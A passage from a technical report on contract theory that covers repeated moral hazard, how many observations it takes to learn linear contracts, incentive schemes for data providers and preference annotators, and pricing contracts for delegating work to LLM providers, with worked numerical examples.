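The rates for visible results follow from how the principal rewards effort. One period is a fraction 1 − δ of the whole relationship, so an adjustment of about that size to the agent's future payoff is enough to motivate one period's effort. Luck makes these adjustments accumulate like a random walk, so the agent's promised payoff moves by about √(1 − δ) over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods that matter most. The loss is proportional to the square of this movement, or 1 − δ, on a smooth boundary, and to the movement itself, or √(1 − δ), at a corner.

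A short list of actions therefore allows exponential convergence when there are many signals about one choice. But in a long relationship, it makes convergence slower than in the smooth case if payments also come from a short list.

For a standard principal–agent problem with continuous effort and pay, Sugaya and Wolitzky also find the constant. Let F(U) be the principal's first-best payoff when the agent's payoff is U, and let I be the Fisher information in one period's signal. For δ close to 1,

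gap ≈ ((1 − δ)/δ) · (c′(a*)²/I) · |F″(U)|/2

Suppose the agent's utility from a wage w is 2√w, the disutility of effort a is a²/4, and the signal is effort plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent's payoff is 1, the first-best is effort 2 at a wage of 1, which leaves the principal a payoff of 1. F″ is then −0.25, so the gap is about 0.125(1 − δ)/δ, or 1.4% of the principal's payoff at δ = 0.9 and 0.13% at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99, a signal one standard deviation above its mean raises the wage by about half a per cent, but the raise lasts, on average, for the rest of the relationship. An agent with ample savings could smooth income without such a scheme, but Radner points out that income fluctuations are often too large for the agent's wealth to absorb.

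The formula resembles the lower limit for n signals about one continuous choice, with δ/(1 − δ) in place of n, but the two quantities are not interchangeable. Raising δ does not strengthen the evidence about any one choice. If the principal took n independent measurements in every period, I would become nI, and the leading term of the gap would be proportional to (1 − δ)/(δn). With δ unchanged, taking four measurements per period instead of one would cut that term to a quarter.

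Dividing the same year into shorter periods does not give the principal the benefits of greater patience either. Moving from monthly to daily periods brings δ closer to 1, but a day's signal contains less information than a month's. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their general limits then depend on the ratio of 1 − δ to the informativeness of a signal. In the standard model of frequent actions, this ratio stays constant as the periods get shorter, so the limit on the gap does not shrink.

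### Does it help to hide results from the agent?

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that hiding results from the agent makes reviews only slightly more effective if both sides are patient. Secrecy can help because an agent who cannot see the results does not know when it is safe to reduce effort. On a smooth boundary, it shrinks the gap to the first-best by at most a constant factor. In the standard principal–agent problem, it does not change even the leading term of the gap, provided the agent's risk aversion does not fall too quickly as pay rises.

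At a corner, secrecy can help by the logarithmic factor in the table. The reasoning is the same as for a single bonus under continuous effort, where the gap is of order 1/√(n log n), except that a review of about 1/(1 − δ) periods replaces the n signals. The pass mark must be close enough to the expected record that one period of slacking matters, so even an agent who always works sometimes fails.

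Secrecy is much more valuable when the principal can punish only by destroying value, not by shifting pay between periods. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2005) studies a principal who alone sees the agent's output. Such a principal loses nothing by paying a constant wage and giving no feedback until dismissal. When the relationship has a fixed end, the best contract destroys resources only after the worst possible sequence of results.

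Suppose the factory worker makes five widgets, each scanned once, and taking care lowers the worker's utility by 1 unit per widget. If the factory penalises each failed scan separately, it needs a penalty of 2.5 units to deter rushing, and a careful worker loses 0.5 per widget on average, or 2.5 in total. The factory could instead impose one penalty if all five widgets fail. Rushing one widget triples the chance of this, from 0.032% to 0.096%, so a penalty of about 1,560 units deters it. A careful worker then expects to lose only 0.5 in total, because the same penalty deters rushing on all five widgets. But if the worker learned that the first widget had passed, the penalty could no longer apply, and the worker would rush the other four. Like Mirrlees's scheme, this one needs penalties that may be impossible to impose.

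### When more periods leave the gap unchanged

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker who watches output accumulate, the best contract is linear, but its payoff never approaches the first-best. In the earlier example with rσ² = 1 and an effort cost of a²/2, the surplus is 1/4, compared with a first-best of 1/2. If these figures describe one month, the surplus over 12 independent months is 3, compared with a first-best of 6. The risk premium grows as fast as output, so the principal still loses half the first-best surplus.

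Dividing the month more finely does not help either. If the month has 30 days, each day's output has a thirtieth of the month's variance, so the total variance is the same and the surplus is still 1/4. Hellwig and Schmidt's discrete-period model approaches the continuous one as the periods become shorter, so the gap remains. By contrast, thirty independent measurements of the whole month's effort would reduce the gap from 0.25 to about 0.016.

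Sugaya and Wolitzky attribute the difference between Holmstrom and Milgrom's results and their own to the timing of pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent consumes only once, at the end, so the principal cannot spread the effect of a bad period over later ones. Hiding the results from the agent would be very valuable here, because a review with a harsh penalty for a low count could then bring the principal arbitrarily close to the first-best as the number of periods grows.

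## How many observations does it take to find the best linear contract?

So far in this report, the principal has usually known the cost of each action and its effect on output. A principal without this knowledge can estimate the best share from data on other agents. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) describes a music platform that wants to introduce a new royalty. The platform runs a pilot with a small sample of musicians, then uses the results to choose one royalty for everyone.

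The number of musicians in the pilot, s, and the number of measurements of one agent's work, n, have different roles, and neither can replace the other. A larger s helps estimate how musicians in general respond to a higher royalty, while a larger n helps estimate how hard a particular musician worked.

The agents are risk-neutral. They differ in their costs and in what their actions produce, but the principal must offer them all the same share of output. Output is scaled so that its maximum is 1.

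### Choosing the share with the best record

Suppose the principal calculates the average profit each share would have earned from the s sampled agents, and picks the share with the highest average. Høgsgaard proves that if s is at least some constant times ln(1/δ)/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ, this share earns within ε of the best linear contract for the whole population. This sample size does not depend on the number of actions or outcomes.

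For a fixed δ, the shortfall is therefore at most of order 1/√s, so halving this bound takes four times as many observations. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.05% only about doubles the number that the proof requires.

The framework comes from *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), where an observation is an agent's full type: the cost of every action and the probability of every outcome it could lead to. Høgsgaard requires only the sample's average profit at any share the principal asks about. Either way, the principal must know how the sampled agents would respond to shares they never received. A platform that has always paid 10% lacks this information, however many musicians it has, because its records can't show who would work harder for 20%.

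### How the proof handles jumps

Profit jumps whenever an agent switches to a different action, as in the sales example. The principal therefore can't check a list of evenly spaced shares and infer the profit at the shares in between, as would be possible if profit changed smoothly. Different agents switch at different shares, so average profit in a large sample can have thousands of jumps, and some share might look profitable only by luck.

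The proof relies on the fact that output, unlike profit, never falls as the share rises.

1. Suppose an agent produces R on average at share α and R′ at a higher share α′. The agent prefers each choice at its own share. Adding these two inequalities gives (α′ − α)(R′ − R) ≥ 0, so R′ is at least R.
2. Divide the range of the sample's average output into bands of height ν, and pick one share that leads to each band. Add evenly spaced shares ν apart. The list contains at most 6/ν shares.
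3. Every other share then has a stand-in on the list that is at most ν away and leads to the same band. Between the two shares, every agent's output moves in the same direction, so no changes cancel out, and the average change is at most ν. The profit from each agent therefore changes by at most 2ν on average.
4. Repeat this with finer and finer lists. A longer list gives luck more chances to mislead the principal, but neighbouring shares on it have more similar profits, so each chance matters less. The combined error is still of order 1/√s.

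The last step, chaining, removes a logarithmic term from the earlier bounds. Dütting and colleagues had shown that on the order of (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε² observations are enough to find a good share. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the two logarithms are 4.6 and 3.0, so the practical improvement is modest. The new theorem also guarantees that the estimated profit is accurate for every share at once, so the principal can compare any two shares.

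The principal only needs to compare shares spaced ε/4 apart, because rounding the best share up to the next of these raises the agent's share by at most ε/4 and never lowers output.

### The lower limit and the constants

No method can improve on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² observations. Dütting and colleagues prove this using two types of agent.

- Hobbyists produce 0.5 on average at no cost, whatever the royalty.
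- Professionals produce nothing without effort. With effort that costs them 0.25, they produce 0.5 on average, so they work only for a share of at least 0.5.

With a share of zero, the platform earns 0.5 from each hobbyist and nothing from professionals. With a share of 0.5, it earns 0.25 from each musician. A share of zero is better if 54% of musicians are hobbyists, because the platform then earns an average of 0.27 per musician, but worse if 46% are, because the average falls to 0.23.

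To come within 0.01 of the best share in both cases, the platform must work out which type is more common. Getting this right 95% of the time takes a sample of about 420 musicians. If the split were 52 to 48, it would take four times as many. With a split of 70 to 30, about 15 musicians would be enough, so a platform may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees when one type is clearly more common.

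The theorem's constants are too large for planning. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires about 600 million observations. By a standard bound, about 18,000 are enough to estimate, with the same accuracy, the profit from a single share chosen in advance. The number needed in the hardest case lies between 420 and 600 million, and Høgsgaard did not try to optimise the constants.

An error of 0.01 may also be larger than it seems, because it is measured as a fraction of the highest possible output. Suppose the most successful musician could bring in $1 million and the average one brings in $1,000. An error of 0.01 is then $10,000, or ten times the average musician's revenue.

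### What more data cannot fix

These errors are measured against the best linear contract, not the first-best. If every salesperson were identical to the one in the sales example, the firm could learn everything it needed from a single observation of one salesperson's full type. The best linear contract would still earn only 3, compared with 3.5 under the best contract of any form and 4 in the first-best.

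A more flexible contract can reduce this gap but takes more data to choose. If the principal can set a separate payment between 0 and 1 for each of m outcomes, Dütting and colleagues show that she needs on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/ε² observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With little data, the principal may therefore do better with a linear contract, even if a flexible one would earn more with plenty of data. If payments have no upper limit, no finite sample is enough. One reason is that a contract with huge payments could lose an unlimited amount on a rare type of agent missing from the sample.

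### Learning while paying

A firm that hasn't run a pilot has to learn from the contracts it offers. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014), in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, study a requester who adjusts quality-based payments over many rounds while workers choose their effort in private. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which each contract is like a slot machine with unknown odds and the requester learns about it only by offering it.

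The usual measure of performance is regret, the total profit lost over T rounds compared with using the best contract in the class every round. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that the lowest achievable regret for linear contracts is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. A simple calculation gives this rate. Suppose the principal tries shares spaced g apart.

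1. The best share on the list is at most g above the best share overall, so using it loses at most gT in total.
2. Finding the best of about 1/g shares from noisy results costs about √(T/g).
3. These losses are equal when g is T^(−1/3), and each is then T^(2/3).

Ignoring constants, a principal with 1,000 rounds would try about ten shares and lose about 0.1 per round, and one with a million rounds would lose about 0.01 per round. A pilot with a million observations has a smaller error, of order 0.001, because each observation shows the profit at every share, while a round of online learning shows only one noisy outcome at one share.

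The T^(2/3) limit applies when agents have many possible actions. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) reduces regret to order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors, when the agent has K actions and K is at most T^(1/3). With four actions and a million rounds, √(KT) is 2,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000. The method first looks for large jumps in output, discards clearly bad shares, and then looks for smaller jumps among the rest, so it never spends many rounds locating a jump too small to matter.

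Most of the remaining difficulty comes from noise. *Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* (Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the principal could see the exact expected profit from each contract after trying it, regret over T rounds would grow only like log log T. When T is a million, log log T is less than 3.

### Why unrestricted contracts are harder to learn

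A principal who sets a separate payment for each of m outcomes has to find m − 1 differences between payments instead of one share. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, prove that the lowest achievable regret in this case is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. Zhu and colleagues had earlier concluded that the number of rounds must grow exponentially with m. Ai and colleagues find that the earlier calculation does not establish its stated exponent when m counts every outcome, and they give a new proof.

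The table shows roughly how many rounds it takes to reduce the average loss to 0.1 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Number of outcomes | Linear contracts | Unrestricted contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 billion |

A principal learning a linear contract can always err safely by giving the agent a slightly larger share. Dütting and colleagues explain that an unrestricted contract can be adjusted safely only within a narrow range of directions, and a small change in any other direction may cause the agent to switch to a much worse action. In the hardest problems, only a tiny region of contracts induces the most profitable action, and the principal learns almost nothing about where that region is by trying contracts outside it.

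Most of this difficulty comes from learning how one agent's hidden actions lead to outcomes, rather than from differences between agents. If the principal learned each agent's full type after every round, regret would be of order √(mT), and about 1,000 rounds would be enough even with ten outcomes.

The hard problems also involve a very large number of actions. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, instead consider agents who have only two actions, working and shirking, and a private cost of effort. The principal knows how likely each outcome is under both actions, so she only has to learn how much more an agent should expect to earn by working than by shirking. Regardless of the number of outcomes, regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3) if the agents' costs vary from round to round, and about √T if all agents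 have the same unknown cost.

### When the agent is learning too

The online results assume that each agent responds only to the current contract, as a new worker might. An agent who stays for many rounds may instead rely on experience, and the principal can exploit this. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent who usually chooses the action that would have earned the most in total so far.

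In their example, a successful project is worth 1 to the principal. Idling costs the agent nothing and always fails. Moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The best fixed shares to pay the agent, 1/3 and 2/3, each earn the principal 1/3 per round, or 200 over 600 rounds. The principal can earn more by changing the share halfway through.

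1. For the first 300 rounds, the principal offers slightly more than 2/3. The agent chooses high effort, and the principal earns about 100.
2. By then, moderate and high effort would each have earned the agent about 50 in total.
3. The principal now stops paying. High effort loses the agent 1/2 per round and moderate effort only 1/6, so moderate effort soon has the better record. It takes 300 rounds for its total to fall to zero, the total for idling.
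4. During those rounds, the principal receives 1/2 per round for nothing, or 150 in total.

The principal earns about 250, which is 25% more than under the best fixed contract. In the second half, the agent loses everything it gained in the first. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, with the right share and switching time, no other sequence of linear contracts earns more from this kind of agent. In some problems, the agent also does better than under the best fixed contract.

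A more careful learner would review each action separately, checking whether another action would have been better in the rounds where it chose that one. In the example, idling would have been better in nearly all the rounds of moderate effort, because pay had already stopped. The principal gains essentially nothing by changing the contract against an agent who learns from such comparisons.

The principal must also know when the relationship will end. If the relationship in the example lasted 900 rounds, the agent would stop working after 600, and the principal would get 250 instead of the 300 from a fixed share. If it ended after 300 rounds, the principal would never receive the free work. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the advantage the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the end date becomes more uncertain.

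## How should data collectors and annotators be paid?

Companies that train machine learning models often pay others to collect and label data. A data provider may collect too few examples, or an annotator may label them carelessly, and the company sees only noisy signs of either. Researchers have applied contract theory to both problems and reached different recommendations.

### A share of test accuracy

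Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, study a firm that hires a provider to gather data and train a classifier, such as a program that flags fraudulent payments. The firm cannot see how many training examples, N, the provider collects, but it can run the classifier on test items of its own. The classifier's average accuracy is

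1 − θ − d/N^p

where θ is the error that remains with unlimited data, d reflects the complexity of the model, and p determines how quickly more data reduces the rest of the error. Both sides are risk-neutral, pay cannot be negative, and a linear contract pays a constant rate times test accuracy.

Suppose a perfect classifier is worth $100,000 to the firm and value is proportional to accuracy. Suppose also that each example costs the provider $1 and that average accuracy with N examples is 0.9 − 10/N.

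1. In the first-best, the provider collects examples until the next one adds only $1 of value, which happens at N = 1,000. Accuracy is 89%, and the firm earns 89,000 − 1,000 = $88,000.
2. If the provider receives a quarter of the classifier's value, it stops when the next example adds $4 of value, at N = 500. Accuracy is 88%.
3. The firm pays $22,000 and keeps $66,000, exactly 75% of the first-best.

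In general, the provider's share is 1/(p + 1)^((p+1)/p), and the firm earns a fraction of the first-best payoff equal to one minus that share. The share is 1/4 when p is 1 and approaches 1/e as p approaches zero, so the firm always earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the first-best payoff. If the share does not cover the provider's costs, the firm raises it until it does, and this lower bound still holds.

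A different share may earn the firm more. In the example, with a share of 3%, the provider would collect about 173 examples and the firm would earn about $81,700, or 93% of the first-best. But the firm would need to know the cost of data and the whole accuracy curve to find that share, whereas the share of 1/4 depends only on p.

The firm needs only one test item. It can pick an item at random and pay $25,000 if the classifier gets it right and nothing otherwise. With 1,000 items, it would pay $25 for each correct answer. The provider's expected pay is $22,000 in both cases, so a risk-neutral provider collects the same amount of data. A risk-averse provider would prefer 1,000 items, because the standard deviation of its pay is about $260, compared with $8,100 for one item.

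### When the firm does not know how hard the task is

An accuracy of 85% may be excellent for a hard task and poor for an easy one, and the provider often knows more than the firm about how hard the task is. If data is cheap enough, the same share works for a wide range of difficulties. In the example, a share of 1/4 earns at least 63% of the first-best for any θ below 0.5, if each data point costs no more than about $156.

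A firm with more test items can use target accuracies instead, as Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023) show in an earlier version of the paper. If the firm knows θ, a test set of order log(d/ε)/ε² is enough for a simple target to earn within ε of the best contract. Training a classifier to within ε of the best accuracy takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so a firm can have enough data to test a classifier but far too little to train one. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, testing takes about 4,900 examples and training takes about 4 million.

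Accuracy targets cost the firm more when only the provider knows how hard the task is. Suppose the task is equally likely to be easy, with accuracy 0.9 − 10/N, or hard, with accuracy 0.85 − 10/N. In the first-best, the firm would pay $1,000 for 89% accuracy on an easy task or 84% on a hard one. If it offered both options, a provider with an easy task would choose the 84% target, reach it with 167 examples and keep $833. To prevent this, the firm has to pay $1,833 for 89%. It can reduce the extra $833, called an information rent, by lowering the target for hard tasks. A target of 83.6% instead of 84% costs the firm about $114 when the task is hard but saves it about $275 when the task is easy.

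The provider may discover the difficulty only after collecting some data. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find that a single target then works well if the possible difficulties are similar, and separate targets work well if the difficulties are far apart.

Over many rounds, the provider may also have to learn what kind of data the firm needs. Compared with a firm that has the best classifier from the start and pays nothing, the firm's total loss over T rounds is of order T^(3/4) with repeated linear contracts, and at most of order T^(2/3) if the firm can observe the provider's effort.

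### A bonus for reaching a target

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies almost the same problem but recommends a bonus for passing a threshold. The firm has a fixed budget and wants the most accurate classifier it can get, so it gains nothing from unspent money. The best contract induces the desired amount of data with the smallest maximum payment.

Suppose a provider already has enough data for 80% accuracy and can reach 90% by spending $1,000 on more. The firm has 100 test items.

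- Under a linear contract, ten more correct answers must be worth $1,000. The firm pays $100 for each correct answer and needs a budget of $10,000.
- Under a threshold contract, the firm pays a bonus for at least 86 correct answers. The provider earns it 93% of the time with the extra data and 8% of the time without, so a bonus of $1,181 is enough.

A score of 86 is the lowest that is more likely with the extra data than without it. Saig and colleagues prove that when the provider has only two options, paying for exactly the scores that extra data makes more likely minimises the budget. They show that this result is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best statistical test between two hypotheses. Paying only for a nearly perfect score could lower the average payment, as it did for the warehouse employer, but the bonus would have to be much larger.

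With more than two options, a threshold contract is still optimal if higher accuracy is always stronger evidence of more data and if extra spending raises the chance of passing by less and less. In experiments with real accuracy curves, the best contract was a threshold contract in more than 85% of cases. Using only simple contracts generally raised the required budget by less than 1%.

The main danger is setting the threshold too high. Suppose the firm in the example wrongly expects the extra data to raise accuracy to 95%. It then offers $1,017 for at least 89 correct answers. At the true accuracy of 90%, the provider passes 70% of the time, so spending $1,000 on data would raise its expected pay by only about $700, and it buys no data. In tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Saig and colleagues estimated accuracy curves from small pilot datasets. Underestimating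 the curve reduced the final accuracy gradually, but even a slight overestimate made it collapse, because the provider switched to the smallest dataset.

The two recommendations differ because the firms have different goals and information. The firm that pays a quarter of the classifier's value spends $22,000 on $500 worth of data. That is acceptable if it wants to secure a large fraction of the first-best with one test item and little knowledge of costs, but impossible on a budget of $2,000. A threshold makes better use of the budget if the firm has a large test set and a reliable estimate of the accuracy curve.

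### Checking an annotator's preferences

Chatbot developers often ask annotators which of two answers they prefer. These labels have no correct values to check against. A developer also trains each model on labels from many people, so it cannot trace the model's performance to one annotator. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to measure an annotator's effort. In their model, effort is the probability a that the annotator considers each pair of answers carefully instead of picking at random.

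The developer can have an expert label n of the annotator's pairs and count how often their labels agree, or show the annotator n pairs twice and count how often the two labels match. With either method, the chance of agreement on one pair is (1 + c·a)/2, and the Fisher information per pair is c²/(1 − c²a²). The gap under the best linear contract is inversely proportional to n times this information, so a method with a larger c needs fewer checks to reach the same gap.

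For expert checks, c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does. If both are 0.7, c is only 0.16, and a careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who picks at random. For repeated questions, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different label the second time.

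The table shows how many checks each method needs to match 100 repeated questions when the target effort is 0.8.

| Method | c | Fisher information | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, pairs with a 70–30 split | 0.16 | 0.026 | 6,500 |
| Expert, pairs with a 90–10 split | 0.64 | 0.56 | 300 |
| Repeated questions, careful annotators 95% consistent | 0.90 | 1.68 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues compare the methods on four preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the two responses in many pairs are almost equally preferred, so even an ideal expert test that used the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 checks to tell whether an annotator was careful enough. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is so much checking that the developer might as well hire the experts to do the labelling. Far fewer checks are needed on the Skywork dataset because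 its preferences are clearer. In simulations with δ = 0.02, repeated questions generally brought the developer closer to the first-best than expert checks did, with the largest advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

No annotators answered questions twice in these simulations, so the advantage depends on the assumed value of δ. Evidence from real annotators is less favourable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. If they were careful both times, c is about 0.36 and δ is about 0.64, and the developer would need about 1,200 repeated questions instead of 100. The highest δ that Liu and colleagues tried was 0.20. If that were the true value, the participants would have been careful only 45% of the time. We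 cannot tell which explanation is right from the rate of agreement alone.

People also rate the same answer inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The paper classifies only one of the inconsistencies it examined as a genuinely unstable preference.

### Consistent but careless annotators

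A careless annotator could always choose the longer answer instead of picking at random. They would then pass every repeated question without reading either answer, while a careful annotator with δ = 0.1 would fail 5% of them. Paying for consistency would reward this shortcut more than careful work. Adding repeated questions or switching between a linear contract and a bonus would not help, because the shortcut produces a better record with less effort. The developer could swap the order of the answers to catch people who always choose the first one, but not those who always choose the longer one.

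Golden questions, which have known answers, make this shortcut riskier. If nearly every careful person prefers the same answer, c is close to 1, and a rule based on length fails whenever the better answer is shorter. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues recommend choosing pairs on which a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, is most certain. The pairs should also look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't work carefully only on the checks.

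They tested this advice with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each annotator chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions, and annotators who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. The golden questions looked like ordinary ones for 45 annotators, while for the other 45 the same two questions included an instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers measured accuracy on the seven remaining questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

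| Type of golden question | Accuracy of annotators who passed | Accuracy of annotators who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions that looked ordinary therefore separated accurate from inaccurate annotators somewhat better. The evidence is thin, because one question out of seven is worth 14 points, more than either difference. An annotator who guessed would also have a 25% chance of getting both golden questions right. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

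The experiment measured how well the golden questions identify good annotators, not how pay affects effort. Everyone could earn the same bonus, and no group received a flat wage or a payment for each correct golden question. The results can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, or whether linear pay would have worked better. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to these three kinds of pay, give them enough golden questions for the contracts to differ in practice, and compare their accuracy on the other questions.

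### Annotators who correct an AI's labels

Golden questions become less effective when an AI system suggests the labels and annotators only correct its mistakes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that careful work becomes more expensive to induce as the AI becomes more accurate, because an annotator who accepts every suggestion is wrong only when the AI is. If careful checking costs the annotator 5 cents per item and the AI errs on 1% of items, a linear contract must pay $5 for each correct label to make checking worthwhile. The payment rises to $50 if the AI errs on 0.1% of items.

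Ordinary golden questions have the same problem, because the AI usually gets those right too. Yin and colleagues prove that under any contract that rewards only correct labels, including one with a bonus for overall accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Their solution is to insert deliberate mistakes into a small fraction of the AI's suggestions and pay annotators for correcting them. If 5% of items contain such a mistake and each correction earns $1, careful checking earns an average of 5 cents per item, however accurate the AI is. This contract is still linear, but it pays for a signal that depends much more on effort. It works only if annotators cannot recognise the planted mistakes, so Yin and colleagues suggest making them resemble the AI's natural errors or reusing errors that annotators have already corrected.

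## What do the results imply for delegating work to AI agents?

When a company delegates work to an AI agent, it usually pays the firm that runs the agent. This provider may be a large developer or a specialist that builds a legal or coding service on other firms' models. The client sees the finished work, but not which model produced it or how much computation it used. Better models and longer computations cost the provider more, which creates a moral hazard problem with the client as principal and the provider as agent.

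### What token billing rewards

Many AI providers charge a fixed price per token, which is a word or part of a word that the model writes. The payment is linear in the number of tokens, which the provider reports and the client does not value. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that this pricing rewards a provider for secretly using a cheaper model. A hospital that receives a poor summary of a medical record can't tell whether a cheap model or bad luck caused it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that token billing can also reward wordiness, while a flat subscription can reward the provider for using less computation.

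A provider that charges by the token can inflate the bill without changing the text. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"), and the provider bills for four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). If providers had to disclose the probability of each token, an implausible split would stand out. Finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard, but Artola Velasco and colleagues built a quick method that still finds plausible splits that are profitable.

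They prove that only a price linear in the number of characters removes this temptation. Each character is also a possible token, so if "Dam" cost less than its three letters separately, the provider would report the letters. If it cost more, the provider would report "Dam" even when the model had produced the letters one by one. But under a price per character, the provider earns as much for a bad answer as for a good one of the same length.

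### Paying a share of the quality

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, derive the best linear contract when the provider secretly chooses both a model and a number of tokens. The client pays a share β of the value of the result. If the provider spends x tokens, the quality is

q(x) = M(1 − exp(−kx))

where M is the highest quality the model can reach and k determines how quickly it gets there. Quality is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and each percentage point is worth 1 to the client. Let c be the cost of a token.

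1. The provider adds tokens until the last one costs as much as it earns, so βMk·exp(−kx) = c.
2. Let τ = c/(Mk), the share at which the first token just pays for itself. The provider then uses ln(β/τ)/k tokens, and quality is M(1 − τ/β).
3. The client keeps (1 − β)·M(1 − τ/β), which is largest when β = √τ.

For example, if τ is 0.04, the best share for that model is 0.2.

A provider with two models compares its profit from each, M[β − τ − τ ln(β/τ)]. If the cheaper model becomes profitable at a lower share, the better one may overtake it in profit at some higher share. The client must then pay at least that share to get the better model.

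Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to six small models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many fields. They also allowed for the tokens a model spends before it starts to produce correct answers. On MATH, the version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters levels off at 50% accuracy, and the version with 3 billion levels off at 82%. The researchers set the costs themselves, at 0.005 per token for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. Applying their formulas to the fitted curves gives these results:

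| Share | Model the provider uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 1B | 510 | 43% | 37.2 |
| Just below 0.367 | 1B | 690 | 47% | 30.0 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 590 | 70% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 3B | 800 | 78% | 0 |

A share of 0.227, which is √τ for the larger model, would earn the client 49 if the provider used that model. But at that share the provider would use the smaller one, so the client does best at 0.367, where the provider switches to the larger model. The switch raises accuracy by 23 points and reduces the number of tokens by about 100, so a client who judged effort by the token count would wrongly conclude that effort had fallen.

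Sreenivas and Larson then trained a bandit algorithm to act as the provider. Over 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, it learned which model and token limit to use at each share.

| Pair of models | MATH, predicted switch | MATH, learned switch | MMLU-Pro, predicted switch | MMLU-Pro, learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
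| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

On MMLU-Pro, the researchers also paired DeepSeek-R1 1.5B with each of the Gemma 4 models. The formula predicted a switch at 0.410 for the larger Gemma model and 0.280 for the smaller one, and the algorithm learned 0.409 and 0.307. In the other four cases, the formula predicted no switch and the algorithm didn't learn one. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers chose most of the costs to produce a switch and gave the algorithm inputs that match the form of their profit formula. The experiment therefore shows that a profit-seeking learner can find the predicted choice, but it doesn't show that commercial providers behave this way.

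Given the remaining errors, it is safer to set the share slightly too high than slightly too low, as in the sales example. If the client offers 0.367 but the provider switches only at 0.409, the client earns 30 instead of 44.6. If the client offers 0.41, it earns about 42 whether the provider switches at 0.367 or 0.409.

### Why perfect measurement does not close the gap

The client in this model observes quality exactly, but the provider still stops too soon because it receives only a share of the value it adds. At the share √τ, the fraction of the first-best surplus lost is

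√τ · h(√τ)/h(τ), where h(z) = 1 − z + z ln z

With this particular quality curve, the provider's profit equals the lost surplus, so each makes up half of the gap between the first-best surplus and the client's payoff. The table gives each part as a percentage of the first-best surplus, for a single model with no start-up tokens.

| τ | Best share | Client's payoff | Provider's profit | Surplus lost |
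|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 85.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 77.0% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 62.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

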